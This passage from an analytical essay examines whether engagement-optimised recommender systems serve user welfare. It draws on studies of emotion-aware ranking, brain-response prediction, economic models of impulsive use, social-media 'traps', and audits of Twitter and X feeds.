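Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, go further and make emotion part of the target. Their system shows the videos with the highest predicted engagement while a user seems well. After three or more days in a row of negative or neutral feeling, a reinforcement-learning agent takes over and maximises

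reward = engagement + k₁ × recovery + k₂ × improvement in the apparent causes of mood

Recovery is a bonus of 1 whenever the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. The last term comes from a statistical analysis of which features, such as viewing time, seem to affect the next day's mood.

Jain and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and 1,000 videos over 30 days, so their test used no data on real people's feelings. They then sorted the users' daily behaviour into five clusters and named each cluster.

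| Simulated behaviour | Label |
|---|---|
| High interaction, consistent viewing | Happy |
| Burst of likes and shares | Excited |
| Passive use, low engagement | Disappointed |
| Much scrolling, little watching | Stressed |
| No activity | Churned (has left) |

Under these labels, someone who watches steadily all evening is happy, and someone who checks the app briefly and then goes for a walk is disappointed. The emotional target therefore largely measures engagement. The model predicts the labels with 98.3% accuracy, but only because its inputs are the same kind of behaviour that was used to define them.

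Compared with ranking by engagement alone, the full system cut the average number of days in negative states from 5.22 to 2.14 and lost only 2.25% of the engagement reward. But removing the emotional part of the reward changed little. Users had 15.45 negative days without it and 14.98 with it. Jain and colleagues write that recovery was slower without the emotional part, but their figures show 7.74 days without it and 7.82 with it. The results for the full system also differ widely between the two comparisons, with 2.14 negative days in one and 14.98 in the other.

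Another flaw in the recovery bonus, which would matter more with real users, is that it rewards getting better rather than being well. The agent receives five bonuses for a user whose mood falls and recovers five times in a month, but none for a user who is content throughout. Because the formula has no explicit penalty for the falls, an agent that plans ahead could gain from low moods. Jain and colleagues acknowledge a risk of unintended emotional manipulation and call for consent and user controls before anyone deploys such a system.

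### Predicting brain responses without a scanner

Few people will wear a brain-sensing headband to scroll through a feed, but a platform could instead predict the brain's response from the content alone. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts how people's brains respond to video, sound and text, as measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Three existing AI models turn the pictures, soundtrack and words into numbers, and a transformer combines these numbers to predict activity across the brain.

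The researchers trained TRIBE v2 on 452 hours of brain scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. On the dataset with the clearest scans, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of the median individual's own scan. In the terms of the previous section, it estimates something like a(i), but for brain activity instead of feeling. To predict a particular person's responses, the researchers had to train it further on up to an hour of that person's scans. Its output is a map of brain activity, so somebody would still have to establish which patterns mean that a viewer feels good.

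Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether such predictions reveal which moments people watch again. They seem to have used TRIBE v2, although they describe their model as the original TRIBE, which won a brain-prediction competition in 2025. The released files they name belong to v2. Their model also covers 20,484 points on the brain's surface, the number that *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) gives for v2. The original predicted only 1,000 locations, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds*.

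Sahu and Pandey calculated the overall strength of the predicted activity in each second of the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, and compared each video's curve with its "most replayed" graph on YouTube. People tend to replay openings whatever they contain, so the researchers first removed the smooth trend over time from both curves. The remaining correlation averaged 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15). The loudness of the soundtrack correlated about as strongly with the graph (0.040). The data make a correlation above about 0.14 unlikely but can't exclude a small one.

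The researchers also tried a more flexible method, training a second model to forecast replays from the predicted brain activity. For videos it had not seen, the model did no better than a forecast that ignored the brain and used the average replay graph of the other videos. Both reached a correlation of 0.47. After a stricter correction for time, the second model's forecasts matched a video's own replay graph (0.14) no better than the graphs of unrelated videos (0.15).

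Sahu and Pandey suggest that training on groups removes the differences between people and between moments that would predict behaviour. The loss of differences between people is not a convincing explanation, because the replay graph also combines many viewers. It may matter more that the model they used covers only the brain's surface. It therefore omits the nucleus accumbens, a deep structure involved in reward, whose measured activity has helped to forecast which songs and crowdfunding projects succeed. Replays are also a poor measure of feeling, because people sometimes replay a moment when they missed a word.

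### Rewarding the signal instead of the state

*Why Meditation Wearables Fail* (Bose, 2026) gives reasons to expect trouble from using an EEG index as a reward, even if the index tracks mood on average. The paper discusses closed-loop wearables, which measure a bodily signal and reward the wearer for changing it. Muse headbands, for example, play soothing sounds when they detect calm. The behaviour that maximises the expected value of the rewarded signal generally does not maximise the expected value of the benefit the wearer wants.

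A calm reading can come from drowsiness, dissociation or the position of the jaw, as well as from settled attention. Someone who breathes six times a minute can get a high score for heart-rate "coherence" even if their mind is wandering. Wearers may also learn to suppress their emotions, which quietens the same signals but can harm the wearer over time. They are unlikely to notice this problem because their score keeps rising. Whatever they learn may also disappear when they take the device off.

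Bose claims that every current meditation wearable has this flaw, but offers no new data, and the research Bose reviews is more mixed. Meta-analyses of heart-rate biofeedback found moderate effects on stress and anxiety, while a 2024 review of mindfulness neurofeedback found fairly consistent changes in brain signals but inconsistent benefits to mental health. One of Bose's remedies is a device that gives no rewards and only sounds a neutral tone when the wearer's mind wanders. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because silence can become the reward and a wearer could still learn to produce it with their jaw. A better proposal is to judge a device only by how people do without it.

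A music recommender that used EE-Motion's valence index as its reward would have the same difficulty, except that the software would search for ways to raise the index and the listener would not have to learn anything. The recommender would try songs and keep those that raised log(alpha right / alpha left), whether they cheered the listener up or only made them clench their teeth.

### Pleasant moments and wanted sadness

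Even a perfect sensor would only register feelings while the user wore it. Suppose a late-night thriller gives a viewer a feeling of 0.6 for half an hour and leaves them tired the next day, at −0.2 for three hours. The total is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.3. A gentler programme gives 0.3 for half an hour with no after-effects, a total of 0.15. A system that measures feelings only during viewing picks the thriller, although the gentler programme is better for the viewer even if welfare consists entirely of feeling good. The gap between measured feelings and welfare is wider if welfare includes anything else. For example, people need to read a report that their local tap water is unsafe, even though it is unpleasant.

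People also sometimes want to feel sad. Tkalčič and colleagues cite research in which people used music to keep a mood as well as to change it, and in which some listeners in a bad mood preferred sad songs. They also distinguish the emotion a listener recognises in a song from the one it produces, since a happy person can hear that a song is sad and stay happy. A system that maximises valence might withhold a sad song from someone in mourning who wants to hear it. Asking people what mood they want, as Deezer does, avoids this mistake but relies on them to know what they want and say so.

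Ifländer and colleagues object that the usual emotion categories leave out what an emotion is about. A sensor may give the same reading for anger at a corrupt official and anger at a stranger's rude remark about cyclists, so a system that avoids anger would demote posts that provoke either.

Finally, long use of a system may change the feelings it measures. Ifländer and colleagues call one form of this "affective self-alienation", in which a person's emotional responses come to reflect the system's influence more than the person's history, but still feel like their own. A user who had gradually come to enjoy whatever the feed offered would score well on any measure of momentary feeling.

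## Why measured behaviour is not the same as welfare

Behaviour is much easier to measure than feelings, which may be reason enough for platforms to optimise for engagement. But there is also an argument that doing so is good for users:

1. People choose what they want.
2. What people want is good for them.
3. What people do on a platform is a choice.
4. Therefore, more engagement means more welfare.

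Treating measured behaviour as welfare relies on revealed preference, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they prefer. According to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026), standard welfare economics equates welfare with satisfying the preferences that choices reveal, provided those preferences are coherent and stable. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water, and should not change their mind because the menu lists the drinks in a different order. Behavioural economists have found that people often break these conditions, for instance by giving too much weight to whatever is immediate.

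The conclusion would not quite follow even if all three premises were true. Choices show which of two things a person prefers, whereas engagement measures how much a person uses something. Someone who finds a bus time in ten seconds has done better than someone who needs ten minutes, although the second person was more engaged.

### What watching a video reveals

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies to recommender systems an objection that the economist Amartya Sen made in the 1970s. An observer who sees someone light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen argued that finding out requires other sources of information, including introspection and discussion.

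Viewing time is ambiguous in the same way. In Brown's example, a user scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds. They may want more videos like it, or it may have caught their eye even though they would rather see something else. They may have hated it, or stopped because their spouse started talking to them.

Behaviour on a platform does not always reflect a choice. Someone who stops scrolling to listen to their spouse, for example, has not chosen the video on their screen. Brown adds that watching something because it caught your eye is barely a decision either. Searching for a recipe and saving it is clearly a choice, but platforms have far more data on viewing time than on deliberate acts like this.

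More data corrects only some of the errors in using engagement to measure welfare. Errors caused by interruptions, such as a spouse starting a conversation, probably average out over millions of views because they affect good and bad videos alike. Errors caused by eye-catching videos don't average out, because a flashing thumbnail has the same effect on thousands of people, and more data only makes the system better at finding such thumbnails.

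### Wanting something and wanting to want it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. Brown uses "second-order desires" to mean those a person endorses on reflection. Brown describes a lawyer who took up law to please her parents. She goes to work every day, so her behaviour suggests that she wants to be a lawyer, but on reflection she would rather be a painter. Similarly, someone may click on every headline about what a 1990s star looks like now and wish they didn't.

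The argument for engagement uses "want" in both senses. The premise that people choose what they want is most plausible if "want" refers to whichever desire they act on at the time, while the premise that what people want is good for them is most plausible if "want" refers to what they would endorse on reflection. The argument only works if "want" means the same thing in both premises, and then at least one of them is doubtful.

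Most of what platforms record, such as clicks and viewing time, doesn't distinguish between first-order and second-order desires. Brown concludes that current recommender systems frustrate second-order desires by design, because nobody can infer these desires from behaviour. This goes a little too far, because people also act on their second-order desires, for instance by muting an account or tapping "not interested", and X's score counts both actions.

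Second-order desires can also be bad for the person who has them. Someone with an eating disorder may wholeheartedly endorse a starvation diet, and a feed that helped them keep to it would harm them even though it gave them what they wanted on reflection.

### Compulsive use

Brown cites an experiment in which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their screen time that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 78% set ones that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance. However, about five-sixths of the screen time remained, and people may have been content with much of it.

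A central question in a Los Angeles trial in early 2026 was whether heavy use can amount to addiction. A 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she had joined Instagram at nine, alleged that Meta and YouTube designed their services to hook young users. *Mark Zuckerberg testifies in L.A. trial* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyers tried to discredit the idea of social media addiction and questioned whether Kaley had it. *Meta's Defense In Social Media Addiction Trial Is Basically A Shrug* (Defector, 2026) reports that Meta distinguished "problematic" use from "clinically addictive" use. When a lawyer asked Mark Zuckerberg whether people tend to use things more when they are addictive, he replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that." *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that four US states made similar allegations about children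 at another trial of Meta that August.

People spend time on platforms that they would have preferred to spend elsewhere, which is reason enough not to equate engagement with welfare, regardless of the diagnosis. The diagnosis may still matter a great deal in court.

Zuckerberg also testified that Instagram used to have goals for time spent but now focuses on "utility and value" (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026, *Takeaways*). Kaley's lawyer produced a 2022 document in which Instagram projected that average time spent would grow from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg said these figures were expectations, not goals. Even if he is right, a company that aims at utility still needs a way to find out how much of it users get.

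### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform could fail to make its users happy even if that were its only goal. It compares the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad.

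In their model, a user looks at one item after another, and two processes determine when the user stops. One is fast and impulsive, and the other is slow and reflective. If an item appeals to the user's impulses, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the user reflects and decides. Four numbers describe the situation:

- **Moreishness (p)** is the probability that an item makes the user carry on by impulse.
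- **Span (q)** is the probability, after each item, that the user still wants more on reflection.
- **Value (v)** is the average benefit of an item while the user still wants more. Once the user has had enough, further items are worth nothing.
- **Outside option (W)** is the benefit the user would get by spending the time of one item on something else.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user still wants more. If the chance of having had enough is one in five after each item, this phase lasts five items on average, and in general it lasts 1/(1 − q) items. Each one gives the user a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase, the user has had enough but carries on for as long as each item triggers the impulse, which takes p/(1 − p) more items on average. Each of these costs the user W, because they get nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together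 gives

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Engagement here is the expected number of items per visit. Users know roughly what a visit will be like, so they stay away if its expected utility is negative, and engagement and utility are then both zero.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.6, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5. The user wants five items on average, each with a net benefit of 0.6, and then looks at one more, with a net loss of 1. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its content.

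| Content | p | q | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Longer span | 0.5 | 0.833 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 |
| More moreish | 0.667 | 0.8 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 (a visit would give −1) |

Lengthening the span and increasing moreishness can both raise engagement from 6 to 7, but lengthening the span raises utility to 2.6, while increasing moreishness halves it. If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, engagement climbs to 8, then falls to zero when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform changes only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always gives the user zero utility. They suggest that this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

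The design of the app also affects moreishness. Autoplay increases it by giving users fewer occasions to reflect. A page of suggestions can also increase it. If each of ten thumbnails has an independent 10% chance of triggering the impulse, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But a longer list also makes the user more likely to find something good, so the best length depends on the content.

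### When engagement is a good guide

Some changes make content both more moreish and more valuable, such as giving a science video a lively presenter. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, with v = 1.6 + 0.8p, and that q and W are as before. Utility then rises from 3 when p is 0 to a peak of 4 when p is 0.5, and falls to 0 when p is about 0.87. Engagement rises throughout this range, from 5 items to about 11.5, so it is a good guide to utility only while p is below 0.5.

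Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case can harm the user without any lapse of self-control. For example, a tutorial that takes two videos worth 4 each gives the user a utility of 2 × (4 − 1) = 6. Stretching it over five videos worth 1.6 each more than doubles engagement but halves utility to 5 × (1.6 − 1) = 3, even though neither version is moreish and the user reflects before every video.

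They also show when maximising engagement is nearly harmless. If moreishness never exceeds a small number α, and the value of all content lies within β of some typical value v₀, then the user loses at most

2β × (engagement with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.02, v₀ = 1.6 and an engagement of 6, this is about 0.33, out of a utility of about 3.5. A recipe library might come close to meeting these conditions, but a feed of short videos probably doesn't, because its items vary so much in value and each one leads straight into the next.

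### Why more data on behaviour may not help

A platform might hope to work out which case it is in by recording more visits. But value does not appear in the formula for engagement, so the length of a visit contains no information about v beyond the fact that the user thought it worth coming. Moreishness and span can't be told apart either. Since p/(1 − p) equals 1/(1 − p) − 1, the formula is the same as

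engagement = 1/(1 − q) + 1/(1 − p) − 1

and swapping p and q changes nothing. The same holds for the whole distribution of visit lengths as well as for the average, because a visit is the sum of two random stretches and their order doesn't affect the total.

For example, suppose W = 1 and compare two services. Service A has p = 0.5, q = 0.8 and v = 1.6, as at the starting point above. Service B has p = 0.8, q = 0.5 and v = 3.5. Visit lengths have the same distribution on both services, with a mean of six items. On average, users of A want five of the six items and get a utility of 2, while users of B want only two and get 2 × 2.5 − 4 = 1. Recorded visits would not reveal this difference, however many there were.

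Surveys could reveal the difference between services A and B. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a formula for the average utility of visits of a given length. On service A, average utility is about 0.7 for visits of three items and 3.5 for visits of ten. On service B, it is about 2.9 for three items and −1.0 for ten. If the platform asked people after short and long visits whether their time had been well spent, it would see satisfaction rise with length on A and eventually fall on B.

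The platform could also learn from behaviour other than the length of ordinary visits. It could suggest a break and see who leaves. A break has little effect on people who still want more, but it gives those who have had enough a chance to stop, and service B has far more of them. The platform could also count its users. People differ in what else they could be doing, so as content becomes more moreish, those with better alternatives leave first. Longer visits by fewer people are therefore a warning sign. However, interpreting any of this evidence requires assumptions about what a break does or why people leave, which the platform can't get from the data alone.

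Some of the model's simplifications favour platforms. It assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will go on average, so no user in the model is worse off in the long run for using the platform. Real users may misjudge this, and when a friend embeds a video in a message, they see it without deciding to visit the platform. The model also assumes that users' tastes do not change as they use the service, so it leaves out any effect of recommendations on preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues simply assume that the reflective preferences are the user's real ones.

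### Whether stated preferences are any better

Defenders of engagement can reply that asking people what they want has its own problems. People may exaggerate in surveys how much they want to watch documentaries. Brown accepts that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them. The lawyer, for example, might never have thought about painting until a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself practising law. Users also tend to ignore the controls that platforms give them.

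Behaviour can reveal things that people would not have thought to say. Brown discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". If both services had shown her only what she asked for, she probably would not have seen these recommendations. But users rarely know why a system has recommended something, and can draw the wrong conclusion. In another of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman sees posts aimed at conservative Muslims and worries that she behaves like one, when the system may be showing her the posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in.

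Stated preferences and engagement are both flawed measures of welfare, but their errors differ, which is a reason to use both. Surveys probably give too much weight to people's aspirations, while behaviour gives too much to their impulses, so a platform can be fairly confident that content serves users well if it does well on both measures. Audits that compare feeds with users' stated preferences are useful mainly because they show how often the two measures conflict.

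When they do conflict, no further measurement can settle which one matters. Zhu considers a model in which people act on a mixture of two utilities:

λ × (long-run utility) + (1 − λ) × (short-run utility)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of long-run considerations at that moment, and a tempting cue may lower it. Brain measurements could sometimes help decide between two such models that predict the same choices. But neither brain measurements nor choices can establish that long-run utility is the one that counts as welfare, because that requires a moral argument.

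### The charge of paternalism

Another reply is that nobody should second-guess what people choose. At the Los Angeles trial, Zuckerberg made this point about Instagram's beauty filters, some of which mimic plastic surgery. According to Duffy and colleagues, he testified that Meta decided to allow the filters but not recommend them, and that denying them to users would have been "paternalistic".

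Adults are entitled to waste an evening, and a company that tries to improve its users may impose its employees' tastes on them. People's considered judgments are also not always wiser than their impulses. Someone who feels guilty whenever they rest might benefit from an hour of silly videos, even though they would never endorse watching them.

But the objection is much stronger against removing content than against ranking it differently. A recommender system has to put something first, so it can't leave users alone, and a company that ranks by engagement has also chosen which of their desires to serve. Meta's compromise relied on this distinction, because users could still find the filters that Instagram did not recommend. The objection is also weak when the users are children. Kaley's lawyer argued that the filters could harm how teenagers see themselves, and said that experts Meta had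 consulted agreed.

A platform can also avoid imposing its own values by judging outcomes by the user's values. Zhu describes a standard called "as judged by themselves", which uses the preferences people would endorse if they were free of errors and lapses of self-control. A time limit that users set for themselves is the easiest to justify, since they have said what they want. Guessing what a user would endorse is harder to justify, because somebody at the company then decides which of the user's choices were lapses.

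### Whether unhappy users can leave

People may stay on a platform without benefiting from it, because those who consider leaving usually compare staying with being the only one among their friends who has left. This weakens another argument made for engagement, that people who dislike a platform can leave, so those who stay must be getting something from it. The model relies on this argument when it keeps utility from falling below zero.

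Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that TikTok and Instagram benefit users by the standard economic measure, but reduce welfare once the measure includes effects on people who don't use them. The same economists give a fuller account in *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

Researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so students had little to gain from exaggerating. They then asked how much students would need if other students at their university were also asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students at their university deactivate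 together.

| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users need when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, including students who don't use the platform | $43 | $9 |

The average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to leave while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. Being off TikTok together with other students is therefore worth $79 more to them than being off it alone. For Instagram, the difference is $53. Users who wished everyone could leave a platform most often said they stayed on it for fear of missing out, which 76% gave as their main reason for Instagram and 40% for TikTok.

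In terms of the earlier model, other people's use lowers W, the benefit of doing something else. Take a user with v = 1.1, q = 0.8, p = 0.5 and W = 1. A visit would give them 5 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.5, so they stay away. If their friends all join and W falls to 0.5, a visit gives 5 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 2.5, and their engagement rises from zero to six items a visit. The user now appears to benefit, but they are worse off than before the platform existed.

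It is less clear how many people are in this position. Judging by the sums of money, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if everyone left. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. The two methods therefore disagree, for both platforms, about whether such users are a majority. Only 5% of students said the same about Maps, a non-social app included for comparison, so the answers don't just reflect a general dislike of technology.

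Among students who didn't use the platforms, 83% would pay something to have everyone leave TikTok and 56% to have everyone leave Instagram. Some may be willing to pay because they disapprove of other people's habits, not because those habits harm them. All the participants were college students, who may feel more pressure to join than older people do.

The experiment measured the value of the platforms' existence, not their ranking, so Instagram might trap people in the same way even if it showed posts chronologically. But the result weakens the inference that people who stay on a platform benefit from it. The number of users is also a less reliable check on moreishness, since people who would otherwise leave may stay because their friends are there.

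## What audits found about engagement and what users want

Audits come closer to showing whether a platform's ranking serves its users than surveys that ask students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok, because those surveys value the whole app. In an audit, researchers compare the posts at the top of a person's feed with the posts the same person would have seen under a different rule. That rule is usually reverse-chronological order, which shows the newest posts from the accounts the user follows.

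### Twitter's ranking against the newest tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online crowd-work site in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's personalised Twitter timeline, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all of the tweets in random order and judged how angry each author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged its leaning and its hostility to the other side.

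The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological lists, in standard deviations. A positive number means more of the outcome in the ranked list.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets in the ranked list were also more partisan and more hostile to a political out-group, by 0.24 standard deviations each. About 46% expressed such hostility, compared with 38% in the chronological list. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

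Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness after seeing the ranked tweets; these were the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would be happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings partly on whether users come back. The ranking seems to have favoured tweets that provoke emotion in general, and anger much more than the others.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether engagement is a good guide to what people want. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Yet users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological list. Since they still preferred the ranked tweets overall, the ranking must have given them either better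 non-political tweets or a different mix of political and non-political ones. The audit therefore found a conflict between behaviour and stated preference mostly in politics. It gives no reason to think that ranking by engagement picks worse tweets about other subjects, such as football or cookery, than showing the newest tweets first.

Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey from 2020 (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). Their politics may have affected how they interpreted other people's tweets. To check, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets' content, and its answers gave similar results.

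Users' reactions to individual tweets don't measure their welfare. People may say they don't want angry tweets about a corrupt official and still be better off for having read one. Asking about one tweet at a time also misses qualities of the whole feed, since someone may like each of ten tweets but not choose a feed made up of them. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their news feeds as a whole, weighing things like the balance of perspectives.

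### Why newest-first is not neutral

Chronological order is a convenient baseline because it requires no predictions, but it is biased towards accounts that post often. An account that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as many places in the feed as one that posts once a day, however little the user cares about its posts.

Engagement ranking also affects the chronological list it is compared with. Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts that appear in their ranked feeds and may learn to write the kind of tweet the ranking promotes. Both effects make the two lists more alike, so the audit may understate how much engagement ranking has changed what people see over the years.

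The audit also can't show which difference between the two feeds matters, because they differ in several ways at once. Twitter's ranked feed predicts individual responses, targets engagement and draws on accounts the user doesn't follow, while the chronological feed does none of these. The audit doesn't justify abolishing personalisation, and KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by experts convened at Georgetown University, calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false choice.

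### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets they had already collected by users' stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. The tweets in the new list expressed more happiness than those in Twitter's, and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility.

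However, almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Twitter's ranking had shown people more tweets from the other side than chronological order did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%), and users' votes removed many of them. Similarly, hostility fell because tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common as before. The researchers also found no significant difference between the new list and Twitter's in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

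Earlier research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues cite, found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. This may be because people favour their own race or religion on impulse and would rather not, but avoid their political opponents deliberately. If so, asking people to reflect will not make their feeds more politically varied.

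The side effect may be avoidable. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, so the rule for breaking ties strongly affects the ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side than under the other two rankings. People may also be willing to read civil tweets from opponents, but the pool probably contained few of them, since it had only twenty tweets and Twitter had picked half of those for engagement.

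In one respect, the exercise makes ranking by stated preference look better than it would on a platform. It ranked tweets by the answers people gave, whereas a platform would have to predict most of those answers from sparse surveys.

### What X promotes and what its users value

A second audit asked about people's values instead of their opinion of particular posts. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition and conformity to rules.

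The researchers recorded how important each value was to each user. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts by the accounts the user followed. The researchers used these labels to estimate how much expressing each value affected X's tendency to promote a post into the main "For You" feed. They then compared each user's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking implied by X's promotions, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

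The posts of followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. X's promotions, however, had an average correlation of −0.150 with users' values (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132).

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What X promotes | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What X promotes (replication) | −0.199 | +0.037 |
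| What the user likes | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| What the user reposts | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| What the user replies to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

A correlation of −0.150 is small. If no values tie, it means that a value's position in X's promotions typically differs from its position in the user's own ranking by 8.3 places (root mean square), compared with 7.7 for a random order and 6.5 for the posts of followed accounts. X's promotions therefore matched users' values slightly worse than a random order would, and much worse than the accounts users chose to follow. Users of both parties overestimated how well the promotions matched their values.

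X tended to promote posts about tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and nature. The paper seems to use one figure per value for all users, rather than one for each user. If so, the negative correlation means that X's ranking generally conflicts with what its users typically value, not that X inferred each user's values and showed them the opposite.

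Epstein and colleagues suspect that the weight given to replies pushes posts that conflict with users' values up the feed. Users' likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a Democrat replies to a post to object to it, the model correctly learns that this user replies to such posts, and the large weight moves similar posts up the feed, which gives the user more to object to. Republicans may be less exposed to this loop because the most popular posts on X are already closer to their values.

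The evidence for this explanation is thin. The data on users' own behaviour cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65, very few to divide between two parties and 19 values. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Epstein told 404 Media that he didn't know why the effect seemed stronger for Democrats, who might see more content they disagree with or be more inclined to answer it.

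Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since given these findings some support. He wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds. According to him, X gave predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. His admission that the problem existed is stronger evidence than his claim that it was fixed, because he has an obvious interest in claiming a fix.

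The paper's figures don't support the claim in *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, Stanford's own account of the study, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most engagement was liking and reposting, which went mainly to posts that fitted users' values. If Epstein and colleagues are right, the problem is that X gave so much weight to a rare kind of engagement that didn't go mainly to such posts.

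The feed a person wants can also differ from their values. Someone who cares deeply about nature may come to X for jokes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) gets closer to measuring what feed people want by letting them set up feeds according to values they chose. The order of these feeds was uncorrelated with that of the participants' engagement-ranked feeds, as one would expect if the engagement ranking didn't take these values into account.

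Both audits describe an older version of X's ranking system. Milli and colleagues collected tweets in 2023 and Epstein and colleagues in 2024, before X introduced its transformer-based ranking and changed the weight on replies.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

An audit shows what a feed contains, but measuring the feed's effects on people requires changing it. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did this in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), a study conducted during the 2020 US election as part of a partnership between academics and Meta. For three months, they gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left the others with the usual ranking.

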